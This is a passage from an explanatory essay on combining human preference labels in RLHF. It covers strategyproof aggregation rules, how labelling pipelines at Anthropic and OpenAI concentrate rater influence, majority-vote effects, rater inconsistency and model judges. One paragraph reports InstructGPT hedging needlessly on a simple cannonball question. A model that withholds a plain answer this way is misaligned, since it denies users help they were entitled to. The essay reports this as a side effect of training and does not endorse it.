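| Median | 7 | 6 |

A has the higher median, although Ana prefers B. If she lowers her score for A from 7 to 0, A's median falls to 4 and B wins, even though both of the other raters prefer A. The developer could prevent this by calculating the gap between each rater's two scores and taking the median of those gaps. With two responses and an odd number of raters, none of whom scores the responses equally, this method always picks the one the majority prefers.

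### A cautious median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which applies the median to the weights behind the scores. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels as probable as possible.) It has four steps:

- Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels.
- Work out the range of weights that is reasonably compatible with those labels.
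- Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature, for every combination of weights within these ranges.
- Train the model that gives the best result under the least favourable of these medians.

In the example with rhyme, Ana reports weights of 0, 0 and 4, and the others each report 1, 0 and 0. The medians are 1, 0 and 0, so A wins and Ana's lie fails.

The paper's guarantee requires the model to be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by combining any amount of humour with any amount of detail. The best model for a given set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each weight then matters, so each feature is decided by a majority vote between more and less. If the developer knew the raters' reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying.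 But real features conflict, since a response can't be both very short and very detailed, and a rater who cares about several features might then gain by misreporting one.

Estimation errors also leave some room for manipulation. With high probability, a rater can gain no more than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is smaller when her comparisons reveal her preferences about everything the model could do. It depends on the pairs the developer gives her, so she can't change it with her answers. Four times as many labels roughly halve the maximum gain.

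The bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first, proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k), covers the difference between the median and the mean and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second, proportional to k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n), covers errors in estimating the weights. Because of the factor k, doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many labels from each rater to keep the second part constant. With 40 raters and 15 features, and ignoring the constant, the coverage factor and the logarithm, reducing the second part to 0.1 would take 2.4 million labels per rater. The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size.

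The first part is also flawed, because its proof includes the claim that the median gets ever closer to the mean as raters are added, which isn't true if preferences are lopsided. Suppose 40 per cent of raters give humour a weight of 10 and 60 per cent give it −1. The mean is 3.4, but the median is −1 for any large number of raters. The method would then remove humour even though including it would maximise welfare. So the claim that the method converges to the best possible model needs a further condition, such as symmetrically distributed preferences.

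### Limiting each rater's effect

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of strategyproof rules for models that choose between two responses to each prompt. The developer uses only the direction of each rater's preference, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating its strength. An extra vote for a response must never reduce its chance of being chosen. The rules also respect unanimity, meaning that they always choose a response everyone prefers.

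This family includes majority voting and random dictatorship. Hylland's theorem allows only random dictatorship, but it covers people who may have any utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. This assumption leaves fewer possible preferences, and so fewer possible lies, which makes more rules strategyproof.

A developer who wants to keep some information about strength of preference can instead limit each rater's effect on the mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, changing one of N scores moves the mean by at most 10/N. With a hundred raters that is 0.1, but a response's only rater determines its mean. Adding nine imaginary scores of 5 to every response prevents this. A single score of 10 then gives a mean of 5.5, and no rater can move the mean by more than one point. If 91 raters all give a 10, the mean still rises to 9.55.

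The imaginary scores reduce the influence of honest raters as much as that of strategic ones, which is a problem for specialised topics that only one person is qualified to judge. Capping doesn't make a rule strategyproof, because raters can still exaggerate up to the cap. If everyone does so when comparing two responses, the result is the same as a majority vote.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

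A developer could implement random dictatorship by training one model per rater and drawing one at random for each prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that chooses its responses with suitable probabilities can have the same average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Raters have no reason to lie, even if they don't know their chances of being drawn, as long as their reports don't affect those chances.

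Ordinary pooled training is close to strategyproof under the assumptions of the earlier lottery result. Each label shifts the model's average behaviour towards the chosen response, so a rater does best by always choosing the one she prefers. The only lie that helps her is to hide her hesitation by choosing the same way every time. If all raters already choose their preferred response every time, pooled training is strategyproof.

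This protection depends on the model continuing to choose at random. If reinforcement learning makes it almost always give the highest-scoring response, raters can again gain by misranking a rival, as the two raters did when they falsely put C above A to help B. If the model had followed the lottery, that lie would have had a downside for them, because the model would also have chosen C over A more often.

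The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores how strongly raters hold their preferences. Suppose nine raters prefer A by 1 point and one prefers B by 20. Always choosing B would give the group 5.5 points more than tossing a coin. A random dictatorship chooses A 90 per cent of the time and gives the group 4.4 points less than the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any choice of fixed chances fails in this way for some set of preferences.

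They found no such extreme conflict in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the possible welfare in all four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how strongly they preferred an option than in which option they preferred, so it mattered little who was drawn. In the language-model data, random dictatorship still left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, but so did ordinary training and maximising total welfare.

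### Rewarding accuracy and charging for influence

Other proposals penalize raters who lie. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, a method by Hao and Duan collects labels over time, takes a weighted average of the raters' feedback and adjusts the weights to find the most accurate rater. A rater who misreports then risks losing influence over later results.

Such a method needs a standard of accuracy, and where none exists it may penalize raters with unusual tastes, as reliability weights can. It also shifts power towards one rater, and if her weight grows large enough, the others can no longer outvote her and the developer must rely on her staying honest. She might have earned that weight by labelling accurately on subjects she doesn't care about, so that she could later use it on one she does. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan assume raters want to influence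 the estimated rewards, whereas real raters may care about how the finished model behaves.

Several other proposals use payments, often based on a scheme from auction theory in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes to everyone else. When Ana lied about rhyme, she gained 0.01 points of utility and the other four raters lost 3.9996. If she had to pay for their loss, the lie would not be worthwhile. But the developer would have to convert utility into money and charge raters for their opinions, when most expect to be paid for them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical for this kind of work.

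## How labelling pipelines divide influence among raters

Developers rarely choose a formal voting rule for their preference labels. They hire raters, write instructions, assign responses to them and discard some of the labels. Each step changes how much one rater can affect the reward model, usually as a side effect of saving money or improving quality.

### Twenty people and most of the data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected labels for an early chat assistant. Workers from two online marketplaces held conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In one set of conversations they picked the more helpful response, and in another they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked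 the more harmful one.

Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the data. The datasets came to about 162,000 comparisons, so if that share held throughout the project, each of the 20 made about 6,500 of them on average. (The workforce changed over time, so this is only a rough figure.)

The work was even more concentrated in *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Five of its 56 contractors provided about half the data.

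None of the busiest workers was close to being a dictator. They gave an average of 4 per cent of the labels each at Anthropic and 10 per cent each for WebGPT, whereas a rater needs more than two thirds of the labels to always decide the winner among three responses. But with the work this concentrated, the labels reflect a small sample of opinions. Two Anthropic comparisons drawn at random come from the same worker at least one time in 31, as they would if 31 people had shared the work equally. For WebGPT, the figure is at least one time in 18.

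Anthropic's workers also wrote the prompts, so a worker who liked to ask about cooking could supply most of the labels on cooking. Her choice at one turn also determined which comparison she saw next.

A limit on labels per person prevents a few raters from providing most of a dataset. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied labels for content moderation, where raters judge whether a moderator should give the same treatment to two similar comments about different social groups. In an earlier dataset, raters could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few may have provided most of the labels. For the new dataset, 1,000 people labelled 20 pairs each, so each person provided 0.1 per cent of the labels. At least ten people judged each of the 1,500 pairs. The dataset cost about $4,000, or 20 cents per judgement.

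With the same limit, Anthropic would have needed 8,100 workers, but developers have reasons to prefer fewer. Ouyang and colleagues kept the InstructGPT team at about 40 because it is easier to communicate closely with a small group working full time. Bai and colleagues invited their selected workers to a shared chat channel, where the workers could report problems with the task or their pay.

When each person has equal weight, a large demographic group still has more weight than a small one. Agis Lerner and colleagues therefore also trained a separate classifier on each group's labels and gave the classifiers equal weight. Together, these classifiers were better than a single classifier trained on all the labels at predicting the judgements of people who belonged to several groups. However, the classifier trained on a group's labels usually wasn't the best at predicting that group's judgements,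 so part of the improvement may come simply from averaging several models.

### One label per comparison

For cost reasons, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so that contractor alone decided the label. The contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so assigning each comparison to a different contractor would have reversed roughly 27 per cent of the labels.

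Ouyang and colleagues limited one kind of extra influence in InstructGPT, that of longer rankings, by dividing the loss for each ranking by its number of comparisons. A ranking of nine responses therefore had the same total weight as a ranking of four, instead of six times as much. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts. If 40 contractors had shared the work equally, each would have ranked the responses to about 830 prompts.

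Bai and colleagues gave the same weight to every comparison they kept in Anthropic's data. They used workers' ratings of preference strength only to drop comparisons marked with the weakest available preference. This still gave more influence to workers who chose that option less often. If two workers each made 1,000 comparisons, and one marked 300 of them as the weakest preference while the other never used that option, the first would contribute 700 labels and the second 1,000.

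Other projects collect several labels for each comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two such public datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), collected one label for some comparisons and more than 20 for others.

| Dataset | Size | Raters per item | Label | Disagreement and removal |
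|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | About 65,000 judgements | From 1 to at least 22 | Choice between two summaries | Leaving out workers with low agreement did not help |
| InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts, about 40 raters | Mostly 1 | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | A screening test favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers |
| Anthropic | 162,000 comparisons, 80% from about 20 raters | 1 | Choice between two responses | Researchers dropped the weakest preferences and banned a few workers |
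| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Score from 1 to 5 for each response | Nvidia combined the scores and left out samples with high disagreement |
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | 4 | Choice or tie, with slight or significant preference | The first release combined the four labels |
| Moderation fairness | 1,500 pairs, 1,000 raters | At least 10 | One of four options | Equal weight per label or per demographic group |

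HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally came out without the individual raters' labels. Anyone who trained on those releases could see the combined verdict but not whether one rater was regularly outvoted. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels with the help of the datasets' creators.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a quarter of raters prefer longer answers, the rest prefer shorter ones, and the developer assigns raters to comparisons at random. With one rater per comparison, 25 per cent of the labels favour the longer answer. If three raters vote on each comparison and only the majority counts, the figure falls to 16 per cent.

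| Share of raters who prefer longer answers | Labels for longer answers, one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

When a developer pays for more raters per comparison but keeps only the majority verdict, the labels contain less evidence of minority tastes. A large minority loses little influence, while a small one loses almost all of it. The developer wants this effect when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes.

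Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that one person can be in the minority on several questions at once, such as formality, detail and style. If 60 per cent of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated questions, only 22 per cent are in the majority on all three. A model that always follows the majority would fully suit only those people.

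To find out how much of the disagreement in real datasets is a matter of taste, Zhang and colleagues first counted the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, ignoring pairs where everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. The pairs they counted made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and listed the apparent causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

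| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that individual preference, rather than rater error, explained most of the disagreements. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, since they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

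Reward models scored many of these disputed pairs as if one response were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and tested it on pairs it had not seen. The scores it gave the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 when raters disagreed, and it rose to 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

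Training on every individual label made the reward models less confident, but they still did not separate disputed pairs from agreed ones well. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some love and others hate. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores. These models identified disputed pairs better, by 0.16 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, so the text of a response contains some clues about whether people will disagree over it.

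### Should developers keep the disputed items?

HelpSteer2's original release left out the samples with the most disagreement. Neither the majority nor the minority of raters has any influence on those samples, and the reward model learns to score from samples on which raters agreed more.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when developers select items by agreement. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's summary data. The first contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, the second those with the lowest, the third a balanced range of agreement, and the fourth a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on another 1,267 comparisons.

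The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set clearly gave the least accurate. Raters split almost evenly on some comparisons in the low-agreement set. For one pair, 11 raters chose each summary, so no single label could represent their views.

The selection also affected which qualities the reward models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

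| Quality rated by experts | Trained on highest agreement | Trained on balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Factual consistency | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.74 |

In one study of summaries, a reward model trained only on the 2,000 comparisons with the highest agreement was better at judging factual consistency but worse at judging coherence and relevance. A rater who cares mainly about relevance might therefore lose influence if a developer removed the disputed items, even if all her other labels stayed in the data. The study was small, though, and removing a few badly split items is much milder than the filtering it tested.

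### Judging raters by agreement

Developers also decide whose labels to collect or keep. The InstructGPT screening test, which included flagging sensitive text, let the researchers' tastes shape the dataset even if they never labelled a training example themselves.

However, the researchers may disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on a set of summary comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. The average researcher would have fallen below InstructGPT's 75 per cent cut-off on these summaries.

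According to Gooding and Mansoor's account of the same project, agreement among researchers rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct mistakes that would otherwise be counted as votes. It can also let one persuasive person decide many items without giving more labels than anyone else, and the final labels would look unanimous.

Combining three raters' labels had a smaller effect. Taking the most common of the three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, agreement would have risen to 81 per cent. The raters must therefore have tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items, perhaps because the researchers had made mistakes or because the raters shared a taste that the researchers lacked.

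Bai and colleagues screened workers by their writing rather than by agreement, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of responses. They later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. This policy left more room for the workers' own judgement, but it favoured articulate people and included no check on whether the disagreements came from taste or inattention.

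Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, say that the industry usually controls quality by comparing raters' labels with experts' labels. They argue that this works poorly for preferences, because careful people can disagree with the expert. They propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer when she sees the same comparison again.

Suppose Ana and Chloe both pay attention to 80 per cent of their comparisons and guess on the rest. When they pay attention, each always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Ana's careful answers match the expert's 80 per cent of the time, and Chloe's match 40 per cent of the time.

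| Check | Ana | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 74% | 42% |
| Agreement with her own earlier labels | 82% | 82% |

The first check makes Chloe look careless, while the second correctly shows that the raters are equally careful. But a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either would score 100 per cent on the second check, so developers would still need another test to catch such a rater.

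### Users as raters

Some labels come from users rather than hired raters. OpenAI's ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to her question and asks which she prefers. She is well placed to judge because she knows what she wanted, but she may click either response just to continue. She is also the only person who labels that comparison.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to filter out careless users. The developer draws the two responses from different models, one known to be better on average. Careful users should prefer the better model more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time. The formula is

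P(user chooses the better model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (average win rate − 1/2)

where attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If careful users prefer the better model 70 per cent of the time, a user who chooses it 60 per cent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The developer then trains only on labels from users above some threshold.

This method assumes that the average win rate is the same for every careful user. Suppose Chloe reads every response closely but likes the weaker model's blunt style enough that she prefers each model half the time. The method estimates her attentiveness as zero, and the filter removes all her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts when the assumption fails. That could help if Chloe's questions differ from other people's, but not if only her tastes differ.

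### Instructions that reach every rater

An instruction can change all the raters' labels in the same direction, so averaging over more raters doesn't cancel its effect. The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore rank a helpful but risky response above an alternative during training and below it during evaluation.

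Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims was why the trained model sometimes hedged needlessly on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result. The forty contractors could have produced this habit by following the same instruction, even if they didn't share a preference for hedging.

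Even short instructions can settle questions that raters would otherwise decide for themselves. For one of its evaluations, the WebGPT project gave raters a deliberately brief guide with a rule that an answer counted as accurate if it had been true at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president. A rater who thought only the most recent answer was right had to set that view aside.

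Anthropic's workers had more freedom, because Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Giving raters more freedom increases their influence on the labels, including the influence of errors they don't check for.

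OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases. The person who writes the instructions can change more labels with one sentence than a typical contractor gives in the entire project. She is not a dictator in the formal sense, though, because she supplies no labels and raters may interpret her words differently.

### When the same rater disagrees with herself

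All these methods assume that a rater has a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people rated items on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where the same person had rated two identical or very similar items, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent.

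| Dataset | Similar pairs rated by the same person | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistency rate of the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 36% | 37% |

The 20 per cent figure for PRISM counts every pair equally, while the 56 per cent figure counts every rater equally. They can both be right if the raters with the most repeated items were much more consistent than the others. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to the labels in the dataset, and the 56 per cent figure may depend on raters with only one or two pairs.

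Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM cases involved the same prompt and response. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, and in another 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that most labels are meaningless.

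In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

When an item has only one rater, her decision becomes the label, even though she might have decided the opposite on another day or with different wording. Using several raters would average out random changes, but not the effect of wording that influences them all in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues add that most popular preference datasets contain no repeated items, so nobody can measure how often raters in them change their minds.

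The findings are less worrying for comparisons with an obvious winner. According to the paper, people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Its data are also ratings, not choices between two responses. A rater could give the same response 50 one day and 100 the next, yet prefer it to a worse one both times.

### One model that supplies every label

Developers can replace human raters with a language model. If a single model supplies all the labels, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto makes that model a dictator. This follows without Arrow's theorem, because there are no other raters whose labels could conflict with the model's.

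Anthropic's constitutional AI method, from 2022, was an early step toward using models as raters. A model compared responses for harmlessness according to written principles, while humans still labelled helpfulness. The developers of Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open model in the experiment with a dishonest user, went further and trained it on preferences taken from GPT-4's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues report that model judges are increasingly replacing human evaluators.

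There are good reasons to use models as raters. Human experts are expensive, and Cai and Li note that this limits how much data a company can collect. People also tire and make careless choices. A model can apply the same written instructions to every comparison, and a developer can publish those instructions for others to criticise. In the academic tests that Lambert describes, model labels do about as well as human ones, which suggests that the savings need not reduce quality.

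Small biases matter more when there is only one rater. Suppose that rater is a model that chooses the longer of two equally good responses 60 per cent of the time. The reward model would then score the longer response 0.41 points higher, and ideal training with β at 0.1 would multiply its odds against the shorter one by about 58. More labels from the same rater would not remove the bias. With human raters, if half favoured longer answers and half favoured shorter ones to the same degree, the biases would cancel out.

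Zhang and colleagues found that model judges consistently pick a winner even on pairs that divide human raters. In one benchmark, such a judge penalised some systems for refusing unsafe requests or asking users to clarify vague ones. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts could train out behaviour that many people would want, and there would be no dissenting labels to reveal the problem.

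The model doesn't choose its role or instructions, so its influence belongs largely to other people. The developer who writes the instructions can change every label by changing a sentence, without persuading or retraining anyone. The company that built the model also has influence, because it trained the model in ways that shaped how the model interprets instructions. GPT-4 had learned from human preference labels, so Zephyr's developers indirectly used the preferences of raters they had never hired.

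### The formal conditions and actual practice

Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem to argue against pooling preferences but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less pressing when there are so many possible responses, and suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than lying.

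| Formal condition | What pipelines do | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of raters | Workers join and leave, and different people label different items | Influence depends on who receives which items |
| A full ranking from every rater | Most raters compare two responses at a time; InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine | Most people's preferences about any given response are missing |
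| A fixed set of options | The trained model writes responses that no rater has seen | A label can affect responses far from the one its rater read |
| Independence | Reward models learn about one pair from labels on others | No rater has to be a dictator, but labels on one topic can affect another |
| Known weights | Each comparison or ranking usually counts equally, so a person's weight depends on her workload and on filtering | Outsiders cannot calculate anyone's weight from combined labels |
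| Honest reports | Developers mostly check for carelessness or disagreement | A careful liar may pass, while an honest rater with unusual tastes may not |
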